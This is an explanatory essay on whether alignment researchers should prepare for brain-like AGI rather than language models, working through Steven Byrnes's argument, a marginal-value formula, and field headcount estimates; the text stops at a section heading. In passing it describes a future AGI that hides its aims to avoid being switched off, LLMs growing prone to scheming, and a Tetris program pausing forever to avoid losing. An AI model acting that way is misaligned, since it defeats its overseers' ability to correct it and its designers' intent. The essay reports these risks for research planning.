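# Should alignment researchers work on brain-like AGI when most of the field works on language models?

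## What brain-like AGI is, and the argument for preparing for it

AI alignment is the technical problem of making an artificial intelligence try to do what its makers intend, or care about human welfare. Most alignment researchers study large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. A few study "brain-like AGI", a future AI that would learn and plan by the same main principles as the human brain. The most prominent of them is Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. His series of fifteen blog posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), is the fullest statement of this research programme. Six of the posts are about neuroscience, and eight apply it to the safety of future machines. Byrnes has kept revising the series and last reworked the opening post in June 2026.

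### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers first train to predict human-written text, one fragment at a time. This is a form of imitation learning, since a system that can predict what a person would write next can also write it. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which human raters or an automatic check score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent.

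Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Byrnes uses the term for AI that can figure things out and get things done the way adult humans, and groups of humans, can. To meet his test, an AI would have to write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, all without human intervention. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argued that LLMs fall far short of this, however well they answer PhD-level exam questions. He declines to draw an exact line between AGI and lesser systems. Someone who already counts the best LLMs as AGI is using a looser definition, and may still agree with him about what those systems can do.

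Byrnes calls an AGI aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those were. A machine that wanted only to design a better solar cell would be aligned if that was what its designers intended. He defines safety separately, by whether the AGI's actual behaviour leads to what its designers would consider a catastrophic accident. *Position Paper* (2025), an essay on what to expect from AGI agents, objects to the word "alignment" because it suggests a single set of values to align with, and people differ too much across cultures and ideologies for there to be one. Byrnes's definition avoids this objection because it refers only to what the designers intended, but it would also count an AGI as aligned if it wanted what a dictator had designed it to want.

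In reinforcement learning, a system learns from reward. A programmer writes a reward function, which is code that returns a number for what has just happened (points won, say, or a fall), and the learning algorithm adjusts the system to collect more reward over time. A model-based system also learns a model of its world and plans by trying out actions in the model before it takes one. In an actor-critic system, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good the results will be. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games, is a well-known example of model-based reinforcement learning. All the aims of such a program come from its reward function. Byrnes points out that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

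### What "brain-like" means

Some set of algorithmic tricks in the brain allowed humans to invent language, science and a world economy from scratch. Byrnes calls an AGI brain-like if it can do the same kinds of things using the same tricks, whether its programmers reverse-engineered the brain or found the tricks independently. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the second of two essays on how he expects advanced AI to arrive, he explains that he does not mean, as readers often assume, a digital copy of a particular brain, software that mimics the electrical spikes of neurons, or a rerun of evolution on a computer. Brain-like AGI would be a kind of machine learning, a category broad enough to include both LLMs and MuZero, which have little in common.

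Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, centred on the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The other, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific evolved reflexes and drives. It also supplies the reward, which is negative for pain and positive for eating when hungry. On his account, every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, comes directly or indirectly from that reward. If he is right, the brain runs a variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that no engineer has yet invented.

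Not all neuroscientists and psychologists accept this. Byrnes lists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and most other evolutionary psychologists among those who think the cortex has a good deal built in. If they are right, he would have to revise his account of the learning part. Much of his worry about safety would still apply, because it depends more on the system planning in pursuit of reward than on how much the system knows at birth.

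The same division explains why a brain-like AGI need not have humanlike motivations. Its programmers would have the learning part and could give it any reward function. The human reward function evolved over a very long time, and nobody knows how to write it as code. Byrnes therefore expects "radically nonhuman motivations" by default, including a callous indifference to whether people live or die.

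A brain-like AGI is by definition able to do whatever humans can do, so the open questions are whether and when anyone will build one, not how capable it would be. The definition is also imprecise. When a reader asked Byrnes what makes an algorithm brain-like for his purposes, he named actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning as probably the biggest single thing, but he would not promise that his work applies to every system of that sort. This imprecision makes a forecast of brain-like AGI more likely to come true, since many future systems could turn out brain-like to some degree, but it also makes it harder to say how much the preparation would help with any one of them.

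Byrnes sorts the possible algorithms for AGI into three categories: brain-like, "prosaic" (similar to today's leading systems, which in practice means LLMs and their descendants) and other. He thinks each is likely enough to deserve contingency planning, and he is glad that other people plan for the two he doesn't work on. He compares the situation to someone in 1870 guessing how humans would one day fly. They might have guessed that flying machines would resemble birds, the airships of the time, or neither, and each guess would have been partly correct. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from large soaring birds but left out the flapping, used propellers as airships did, and added much of their own. AGI could be a similar mixture. The comparison also suggests that early preparation may be only partly useful, since a person who studied the dangers of birdlike flight in 1870 would have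 learned something useful about gliding but wasted the time they spent on flapping.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a catastrophe if it arrives without new alignment techniques, and he hopes that the people trying to invent it keep failing until such techniques exist. He has devoted his career to the subject, so people often assume that he is keen on the technology. In a passage he added in June 2026, he likens himself to people who work on earthquake safety, who don't love earthquakes but prepare because they will come. He contrasts them with people who work on rocket engine safety, who mostly love rockets.

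### The argument in six premises

In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, Byrnes gives two answers to the question why he does not work on LLMs. The one he labels diplomatic is that nobody has AGI yet, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will be, and the field should hedge its bets by having different people prepare for different kinds. Brain-like AGI is, he adds, by far the more under-resourced case. His undiplomatic answer is a guess that training of the LLM sort will never lead to AGI in his sense. The diplomatic answer is the more interesting one to test, because it could persuade someone who thinks LLMs the likelier route. Spelled out, it comes to six premises:

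1. Brain-like AGI may well be the first AGI that matters.
2. It would need alignment work that research on LLMs does not supply.
3. Very few people do that work.
4. Progress on it is possible now, before the system exists.
5. Without an effort now, nobody would finish the work in time.
6. Doing the work does not cause more harm than it prevents.

The conclusion is that one more alignment researcher does more good by preparing for brain-like AGI than by working on LLMs. Some of the premises are matters of degree, so a shortage of people preparing, for instance, can make up for a modest chance that brain-like AGI is ever built. But if the work does net harm, the argument fails however strong the other premises are.

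**Which AGI comes first.** There may be several workable routes to AGI, and the first to succeed would change the world for any that followed. A powerful LLM-based system might solve the alignment of its successors, or it might leave no one able to work on the problem. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guessed, without a survey, that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He puts the probability that a sufficiently brain-like AGI will eventually arrive well above one half. The Alignment Forum post *my research agenda and work* takes an intermediate position. It describes LLMs with added systems for continuous learning and self-direction as the most likely route to an AI capable of taking control, but grants that something like Byrnes's scenario could happen first.

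The premise allows for LLMs to keep improving. Byrnes used to predict a "plateau" but has withdrawn the word. In a June 2026 note at the top of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he observes that chess engines get stronger with every version but none of them is going to take over the world. On this view, LLMs might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This claim is more careful than the old one but harder to test, because a new record counts against it only if the task draws on abilities that LLMs supposedly lack.

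**Why LLM research might not carry over.** The argument is that LLMs and brain-like AGI get their competence from different sources. When an LLM produces a step in a clever plan, Byrnes argues, the explanation is "99%" that a human would have written something like it in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> before any training, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On those figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, which is nearer 95% than 99%, but it still supplies most of the competence if the guesses are roughly right. An LLM also picks up decent behaviour from the text it imitates, and later training can favour that behaviour.

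Unlike a language model, which imitates people, a brain-like AGI would learn facts from them without adopting their desires. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if he already wants some. The AGI's desires would have to come from its reward function, which is code, and a learning system satisfies code literally, even when that defeats its purpose. For example, one program that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The alignment problem then becomes finding a reward function (and a training environment) that produces real concern for people, and methods for selecting among an imitator's habits do not obviously help with that.

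Byrnes himself points to a weakness in the argument. Developers are relying more on reinforcement learning for LLMs, and he thinks this makes LLMs more prone to scheming. If the trend continues, LLM researchers will run into much the same problem and have their own reasons to solve it. Premise 2 would then be somewhat weaker, although work on reward-driven agents would become useful for both LLMs and brain-like AGI.

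When Byrnes claims that brain-like AGI is badly under-resourced, he means useful effort, so a fair count has to include useful research that people do for other purposes. Whether newcomers could achieve anything is a separate question. One objection is that researchers cannot fix a machine that does not exist. Byrnes concedes that a lot of safety work will have to wait for the details of the design, but he replies that anyone can already study brains and the general behaviour of reward-driven planners. *15. Conclusion*, the last post of his series, lists eight open problems for researchers and funders to take up.

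Byrnes argues that work on reward functions for brain-like AGI should start now because he expects its developers' usual method to fail eventually. They will try an obvious reward function, watch what the system does, switch it off when it misbehaves, change something and try again, as reinforcement learning researchers do today. He expects this method to keep producing better demonstrations and more profit for quite a while, which leaves little commercial pressure to find another. It stops working once the system plans well enough to foresee being switched off as an obstacle and hides its aims. If the developers notice in time, they will search the literature for a reward function that still works, and Byrnes wants that literature to exist by then. New ideas also take time to win people over; he cites evolution and plate tectonics, which needed decades. The case for starting now fails if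 later researchers with a half-built system to study, or AI systems themselves, could do the work quickly enough.

Working out how the brain produces desires may also help someone build a brain-like machine. Byrnes takes this kind of risk seriously. He keeps much of his reasoning about why LLMs fall short private because, if it is right, it could bring AGI sooner. He also says that nearly everyone working towards safe AGI thinks many of the others are making things worse, and that some of them probably think this about him.

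### Two claims that do not follow

The conclusion compares two places where one additional person could work, and both may be worth having, so it doesn't imply that work on LLMs is useless. Byrnes says explicitly that he could be wrong about LLMs and that he does not want to discourage planning for the possibility that they reach superintelligence. In his undiplomatic answer, though, he regards the world before the change of paradigm as the lesser problem. Anyone as confident of that as he is will value LLM alignment less, but someone can accept all six premises without sharing his confidence.

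The argument also doesn't imply that most researchers should switch to brain-like AGI. The first people to work on a problem that few others are working on can take the most promising questions, so the benefit of switching shrinks as more people switch. The field might be right to send its next ten recruits to brain-like AGI while keeping nine-tenths of its researchers on language models.

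## What one more researcher is worth

The faster a field runs out of promising questions as people join it, the more a shortage of researchers can make up for a low chance that anyone ever builds brain-like AGI. A short formula lets us weigh the shortage against that chance.

### The formula

Take a single paradigm, meaning a family of AI systems that share a basic way of learning, such as LLMs. Let *p* be the probability that it produces the first AGI that matters. Let *s* be the stakes, or how much better the future would go, if that paradigm did arrive, with its alignment problem solved than with no work on the problem at all. If *n* researchers work on it, let *g*(*n*) be the share of the problem that they can expect to solve. Their work pays off only if the paradigm arrives, and then in proportion to their progress, so its expected value is

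*p* · *s* · *g*(*n*)

One more researcher changes only the last term. The extra progress is *g*(*n* + 1) − *g*(*n*), which on a smooth curve is close to the slope of the curve at *n*, written *g*′(*n*). The marginal value of a researcher, meaning the expected benefit of adding one more, is therefore

*p* · *s* · *g*′(*n*)

Comparing the result of this formula for LLMs and for brain-like AGI shows where the next recruit should go. The comparison doesn't depend on each field's total progress, so a field can have achieved a great deal and still be a poor place for one more person. The formula also assumes that work on LLMs does nothing for brain-like AGI, which is too strict, and the next section covers the overlap.

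The break-even probability is the chance of brain-like AGI at which one more researcher does equal good in either field. If the stakes are equal, it depends only on how much progress that researcher would bring in each. If they would bring 200 times as much progress in brain-like AGI as in LLMs, the break-even odds are 1 to 200. Unequal stakes shift these odds in proportion. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that brain-like AGI leads to catastrophe by default might think alignment work would make twice as much difference in that world, and would then need only half those odds, or 1 to 400.

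### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, have long used a close relative of this formula. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference wiki, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave it a formal version in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published that version in 2016. As 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out, the good done by an extra person is the product of three factors:

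- scale: good done per percentage of the problem solved;
- solvability (or tractability): percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources per extra person.

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra person. In the notation above, scale is *p* · *s*. Neglectedness is 1/*n*, since one recruit enlarges a field of *n* people by that fraction, and solvability is *n* · *g*′(*n*). Multiplying the three gives back *p* · *s* · *g*′(*n*).

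*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that this product is correct whatever the curve looks like, so nobody can use it to predict how future work on a problem will go. Neglectedness is just one divided by the number of people working on a problem. On its own, it is a guide to where people should work only if solvability is about the same in large fields and small ones.

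80,000 Hours measures solvability by the share of the remaining problem that doubling the direct effort would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* says a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from an easy problem and 1% from a slow one. If every doubling solves the same share, *g* is a logarithm, and an extra person achieves ten times as much in a field with a tenth of the people. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, from 80,000 Hours' current career guide, treats this as the most plausible shape, but allows that returns might diminish somewhat faster or slower. It adds that for a problem that needs solving only once, such as developing a malaria vaccine, the relevant effort is the total over the history of the research. Strictly, then, *n* should be accumulated years of work, and the current headcount is a rough substitute.

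### Why returns might be logarithmic

The case for the logarithm comes mostly from a series of posts that Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) is about problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows their difficulty to within a factor of ten. One example is writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to what Byrnes needs for a reward function.

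Suppose that such a problem has a difficulty *D*: spending *D* solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. If people have no idea of the order of magnitude, a reasonable simplification is to spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale between *x*, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and *y*, the most that could be needed. The chance of success by the time they have spent *z* is then

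ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

and each doubling of effort adds the same amount to it. For a problem that might take anything from 10 to 100,000 years of one person's work, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. The next unit of effort adds 1/(*z* · ln(*y*/*x*)), which shrinks in proportion to the effort already spent. If people have reached *z* without success, they can rule out the lower difficulties, and the chance from the next unit rises to 1/(*z* · ln(*y*/*z*)). The factor of 1/*z* is still there. It also appears if the belief follows a Pareto distribution, another common way to represent ignorance of scale.

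Cotton-Barratt makes a second argument about research fields, which contain many problems. Suppose the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the benefits of solving them. There will then be about as many problems of difficulty 100 as of difficulty 10. Solving the harder batch takes ten times the resources and yields roughly the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in resources produces the same progress. This holds approximately whether researchers choose the best problems, take the easiest first, or work on everything at once, though returns fall a little more slowly if they work on everything at once. In one model field of 100 problems, an extra unit of effort was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were logarithmic.

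As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States follow the same pattern. These are large, established areas, unlike research on brain-like AGI, and Cotton-Barratt says his reasoning doesn't hold at the very start of a field. He mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Returns diminish much more slowly with a square root, though Cotton-Barratt notes that it is unclear how well a count of contributors tracks progress.

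He describes another exception that may apply here. If a project combines a task of unknown difficulty with a routine part that is sure to require 1,000 units, the first 1,000 units bring no chance of success. Anyone who wants to base an AGI's reward function on the human one probably has to finish a good deal of ordinary neuroscience first, even if they start early.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented, and the next section looks for the real headcounts. Suppose 1,000 people work on aligning LLMs and 5 work on brain-like AGI. Suppose also that the first AGI that matters has a 95% chance of coming from LLMs and a 5% chance of being brain-like, and that the stakes are equal, so *s* = 1.

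If *g*(*n*) = ln *n*, the slope is 1/*n*. One more LLM researcher is worth 0.95 × 1/1,000 = 0.00095. One more researcher on brain-like AGI is worth 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01, about ten times as much, even though brain-like AGI is nineteen times less likely. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the break-even probability always equals the share of researchers who already work on the less likely paradigm, here 5 out of 1,005, or about 0.5%.

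Estimates of this kind are so rough that people who use them want a wider margin than ten to one. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses to score problems, a factor of ten is two points. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is four points or more, and regards a gap of three or less as closer to a tie.

The choice of curve matters more. On the curve ln *n*, adding four researchers to a field of one achieves as much as adding 800 to a field of 200, because both are fivefold increases. Anyone who finds that hard to believe can use *g*(*n*) = ln(1 + *n*/50) instead. Its slope is 1/(50 + *n*), so the first researcher adds about a fiftieth of a unit and the fiftieth adds about half as much as the first. Early researchers still add more than late ones, but the difference is much smaller than on ln *n*.

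This change hardly affects the large field, where the slope falls from 1/1,000 to 1/1,050, but in the small field it falls from 1/5 to 1/55. One more LLM researcher is now worth 0.95/1,050 and one more researcher on brain-like AGI is worth 0.05/55, which are both about 0.0009. The advantage of adding a researcher to brain-like AGI disappears, even though the probabilities, stakes and headcounts haven't changed.

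The table repeats the calculation for other curves. The advantage is the value of one more researcher on brain-like AGI divided by the value of one more on LLMs.

| Curve *g*(*n*) | Slope at 5 people ÷ slope at 1,000 | Advantage when *p* = 5% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *n* | 200 | 10.5 | 0.5% |
| ln(1 + *n*/10) | 67 | 3.5 | 1.5% |
| ln(1 + *n*/50) | 19 | 1.0 | 5% |
| √*n* | 14 | 0.7 | 6.6% |
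| ln(1 + *n*/200) | 5.9 | 0.3 | 15% |

If the square-root curve that Wagner-Döbler found for new fields applies to both fields, the comparison slightly favours LLMs. If it applies only up to 100 people and returns are logarithmic beyond that, the comparison again favours brain-like AGI, by about 2.4 to one. So the argument depends on how productive the first few dozen researchers in a field are, and the evidence for logarithmic returns is least informative about that range.

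The choice of curve changes the answer only for people who put the chance of brain-like AGI coming first somewhere between half a percent and 15%. Someone who gives it an even chance would favour working on it on every curve in the table, while someone who gives it one chance in a thousand would favour LLMs on all of them. The diplomatic version of Byrnes's argument is aimed largely at people within that range.

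### When neglect is a bad sign

All the curves in the table get flatter as a field grows. At very small sizes, a curve might get steeper instead, because a few isolated researchers have nobody to check their work, train newcomers or organise a workshop. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can sometimes increase when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. In its earlier framework, it was less sure of this, because the first people in an area also find out whether the area is worth working on.

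The forum user sbehmer gives an economic reason for doubt in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018). In a competitive market, a firm with increasing returns can undercut its rivals and grow until its returns diminish. Researchers in a field with increasing returns would have to persuade donors to fund its growth, and donors rarely know such opportunities exist. Small fields could therefore stay below the size at which they become productive. If research on brain-like AGI is in that position, one recruit adds little but a group of twenty might add a lot, so a funder would do better to evaluate the whole group.

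*Against neglectedness* (2017) objects that "percentage solved" is a poor measure for some problems, such as eliminating an infectious disease, because nearly all the value comes with the last step. Cotton-Barratt's model is also all-or-nothing, but people who don't know where the threshold lies can still expect smooth returns, which partly answers the objection. This answer doesn't work when they know roughly where the threshold lies. Commenting on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), one reader gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have supplied the world, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. The reader adds that early work can still be valuable by attracting later funding.

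People may also have neglected a problem for good reason. In sbehmer's model, you can see part of a cause's importance and tractability, *a*, but not the rest, *u*. If the cause receives resources *r*, its total impact is (*a* + *u*) · ln *r*, and its marginal impact is (*a* + *u*)/*r*. If other people choose causes without regard to *u*, the best estimate of marginal impact is *a*/*r*, which is higher the more neglected the cause is. But if they know something about *u*, they will have favored causes where it is high, so a small *r* suggests that *u* is low. In the extreme case, where everyone else is rational, well informed and shares your values, they will already have evened out the marginal impact of all the causes that get any resources, so you can't learn anything from how neglected a cause is.

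Alignment researchers are closer to that extreme than most donors are, because they want roughly the same thing and know a lot about AI. In the worked example, a field that believed the chance of brain-like AGI was 0.5%, and that returns were logarithmic, would assign 5 of its 1,005 people to work on it. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and concludes that the next recruit should work on it is in effect claiming that the field's allocation is too small by a factor of ten.

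sbehmer suggests looking for causes that people neglect for reasons unrelated to their impact, and preparing for brain-like AGI may be one. Researchers can run experiments on LLMs today, and the companies that sell LLMs pay people to do so. Preparing for brain-like AGI takes both neuroscience and machine learning, and 80,000 Hours lists the intersection of two disciplines among the areas academia is most likely to neglect. These reasons surely explain part of the shortage of researchers, but nobody has measured how much.

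Low tractability could account for another part. Kwa argues that tractability seldom varies by more than a factor of 100 between problems. Suppose doubling the effort normally solves 10% of a problem. If a problem were ten times less tractable, solving that 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, and few problems are that hard to solve. If it were ten times more tractable than normal, a single doubling would solve all of it. This argument counts against extreme differences, but a tenfold difference would still cancel nearly all of the advantage in the example. Kwa also makes an exception for problems nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. For brain-like AGI, Byrnes's list of eight open problems at least gives researchers places to start.

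In *ITN 201* (2025), the forum author Lizka warns that people making these calculations often define a problem broadly when they estimate its scale and narrowly when they count who is working on it. For brain-like AGI, that would mean including everything that has to go right for such a system to be safe, but counting only the researchers who use the label. If the useful effort is equivalent to 50 people instead of 5, the tenfold advantage on the curve ln *n* almost disappears. Lizka also warns against ignoring future investment, and against assuming that an approach can solve the whole problem if enough people join. Some approaches turn out not to work, and *g*(*n*) should include the chance of that. In Lizka's view, such estimates work best for narrow, well-understood problems of a similar kind, like malaria and diabetes. Today's chatbots and a machine that nobody has designed are far from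 meeting those conditions.

### AE Studio's calculation

In *Neglect*, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, tries to show mathematically that experts dismiss neglected ideas too readily. It compares a plan for solving alignment to a chain of 1,000 links, each with a 0.5% chance of being flawed. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.995<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.66%. Suppose a critic judges each link correctly 98% of the time. About 5 of the 1,000 links are flawed, and the critic will catch nearly all of them, but will also condemn about 20 of the 995 sound ones. Only about 20% of the links the critic condemns are therefore flawed. The company concludes that people who discard a line of research because they think they have spotted a flawed link are most likely making a mistake.

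The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because it treats a result about one step as a result about the whole plan. Before any criticism, the plan had a 99.3% chance of failing at some step. After the critic rejects one step, the chance of failure is about 99.5%. On AE Studio's own numbers, someone who drops the plan is almost certainly dropping one that would have failed, even if the critic is wrong about that step. The numbers do support the view that a single objection should hardly change anyone's opinion of a plan with so many steps, since the plan was already very unlikely to succeed.

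The 20% figure also depends on the assumed flaw rate. If each link has a 10% chance of being wrong, which seems more realistic for a claim in a new field, then a link the critic objects to is wrong about 84% of the time. An argument with six links at this flaw rate has a 53% chance of being sound before the critic objects to one of them and about a 9% chance afterward, so the critic is well worth listening to.

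In a simpler calculation, the company supposes that there are 100 neglected approaches to alignment, each with an independent 1% chance of proving crucial. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. This is a reasonable case for a field to try many approaches, but it helps much less with one person's choice, because that person can join only one approach, with a 1% chance. The approaches are also unlikely to be independent, since several might fail for the same reason, and the 1% is an assumption. If a well-staffed approach has a larger chance of success, the comparison again depends on *p* · *s* · *g*′(*n*) and the shape of the curve.

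### Replacement and personal fit

The formula assumes that a recruit is a net addition to the field, which is often wrong. 80,000 Hours recommends asking how likely it is that someone else would step in. Suppose a company has one post in LLM alignment, and the runner-up would do the job 80% as well as the person it hires. Taking the post then adds a fifth of a researcher, and the marginal value in the worked example falls from 0.00095 to 0.00019. This leaves out any good the runner-up does elsewhere. Few people compete to work on brain-like AGI, so a newcomer with independent funding displaces nobody. But if a single funder pays for a fixed number of places, a newcomer there displaces someone too.

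Differences in personal fit can be as large as any in the table. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and its scoring system allows a factor of ten between a reasonable fit and an exceptional one. The relevant difference here is how much better the same person would do in one field than in another, and one commenter on Kwa's post doubts that this is as large as a hundredfold. A tenfold difference would be enough to bring the example close to a tie. An engineer who is excellent at experiments on LLMs and bored by neuroscience could lose nearly all the advantage of switching, even if the curve is ln *n*. For a neuroscientist who has never trained a language model, the same difference would favour brain-like AGI and could outweigh a much less favourable curve.

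## How many people work on it, and how much other research carries over

The worked example assumed 1,000 people working on LLMs and 5 on brain-like AGI. Both numbers are close to published estimates, but the second is more certain. The first could be anywhere from a few dozen to well over a thousand, depending on what counts as alignment research.

### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed count. It lists 70 organisations that do or once did technical safety research and estimates the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. For each organisation, the author looked at its team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an intuitive guess. The total for 2025 is about 600 FTEs, up from about 300 in the author's 2022 estimate. Another 500 people do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Byrnes is the only entry in the category "brain-like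 AGI safety", with one FTE.

The count is probably too low for the big companies. It lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader replied that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40. The author tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and acknowledged that many other staff might do some safety work. Another reader noticed that the new dataset also raised the figures for past years. The reader calculated that if later revisions follow the same pattern, the real total would be 50 to 100% higher than the current figure, or 900 to 1,200 people. But part of the upward revision came from a change of method, so this inference is shaky.

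Only rougher figures exist for 2026. The author's growth rate of 21% a year would bring the 2025 total to about 730. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that almost nobody is directly trying to align superintelligent AI. It names as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. One commenter called this a significant overstatement and put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, reasoning that much of what people learn from today's models will probably still matter for stronger ones.

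This dispute affects the comparison with brain-like AGI. Byrnes and the few others in his field are all trying to align a very powerful future system, so the count of LLM researchers should use the same standard, which might reduce it from 1,000 to 50. With logarithmic returns and no overlap between the fields, the break-even probability would then be 5 out of 55, or 9%, instead of 0.5%.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) breaks the field down by research agenda. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and warn that they are not specialists in almost any of them. They estimate 1 to 5 FTEs for brain-like AGI safety, name Byrnes as the researcher and the Astera Institute as the funder, and give no sum of money. Some of their other estimates are much larger:

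| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Funders include |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting an LLM's behaviour during training) | more than 500 | most of the industry |
| Finding concepts such as deception inside a model | 50–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic |
| Guaranteed-safe AI (outputs that provably meet a specification) | 10–100 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 10–50 | Coefficient Giving, AI companies |
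| Weak-to-strong generalisation (weaker models supervising stronger ones) | 2–20 | AI companies |
| Scientist AI (powerful models that do not act as agents) | 1–10 | ARIA, Gates Foundation |
| Human inductive biases (how people learn traits such as honesty) | 4 | Google DeepMind, academic groups |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | Astera Institute |

The figure for iterative alignment includes the teams at most AI companies that train models further after the initial training on text prediction. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* evidently leaves out most of these teams, since it counts only 85 people across the three leading companies. Combining the two sources and allowing for some overlap gives roughly 1,000 people, so the number in the worked example is reasonable for a broad count.

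The table also shows that brain-like AGI is not the only neglected agenda. Someone who wants to work where few others do could join Scientist AI or weak-to-strong generalisation, and the latter is work on LLMs. A new LLM alignment researcher doesn't have to join the 500 people already working on iterative alignment. The slope for LLMs in the worked example is an average over crowded and neglected questions, so a well-informed newcomer should be able to contribute more than it implies by choosing a neglected one.

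Byrnes attributes the shortage to a widespread expectation that LLMs will lead smoothly to superintelligence. He guesses that more than 95% of people in the field share it, but his evidence is informal. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he places nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and several policy organisations in this group, and he once scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum before he found one that didn't concern LLMs or assume they would scale. Even if only 86% of posts fitted that description, a run of 20 would turn up about one time in twenty, so this doesn't rule out a share rather lower than 95%. In the staffing data, about 38 of the 600 FTEs, or 6%, are in the categories for reinforcement learning safety, agent foundations (the abstract theory of goal-directed systems) and brain-like AGI. That is roughly consistent with his guess, although a category is poor evidence of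 what its members believe.

Byrnes adds that many people in the group will agree, when asked directly, that AI algorithms could change a great deal before superintelligence, but will answer every other question as if no change were coming. These people might accept the diplomatic version of his argument without changing any forecast, because they would only have to act on a possibility they already admit.

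### Who else works nearby

Several groups combine neuroscience with AI and mention safety. It is reasonable to count only those whose research would help someone choose the reward function or training environment of a system that learns from reward without first imitating people.

Most of the money at Byrnes's own institute fails this test. Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for work on how neurons represent faces and objects. Two months later, McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, committed more than $1 billion in resources over a decade, or about $100 million a year, to building AGI on principles taken from the brain. If a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, five would cost 1.5% of that annual amount.

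McCaleb, who runs Astera, describes the AGI programme as safety work too. It aims for "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", and McCaleb expects brain-inspired systems to be more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive. Byrnes's division of the brain gives a reason to doubt this, because a machine could perceive and plan as people do without sharing their motives. Before George joined Astera, Byrnes complained that almost everyone he could think of who was trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful described the work in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

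AE Studio applies ideas from neuroscience to LLMs. In one project, inspired by research on empathy, it trains a model to represent itself and others more similarly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, surveys a wide range of proposals, including training AI systems on recordings of brain activity and using neuroscientists' methods for interpretability. Much of this could make existing kinds of network safer, but only a little of it addresses the question of what to reward. The human inductive biases agenda comes closer to that question. Its four or so researchers hope to learn how people acquire traits such as trust and honesty, so that future AI systems can acquire them too.

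Arb Research lists work by Byrnes, Seth Herd, Andreas Stuhlmüller, and Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead under brain-like AGI safety. These people have other projects, so an estimate of 1 to 5 FTEs seems fair even with all of them included. Premise 3 holds for dedicated work, but whether it holds for useful work depends on how much of what the other thousand people do would also help with brain-like AGI.

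### Why Byrnes expects little to carry over

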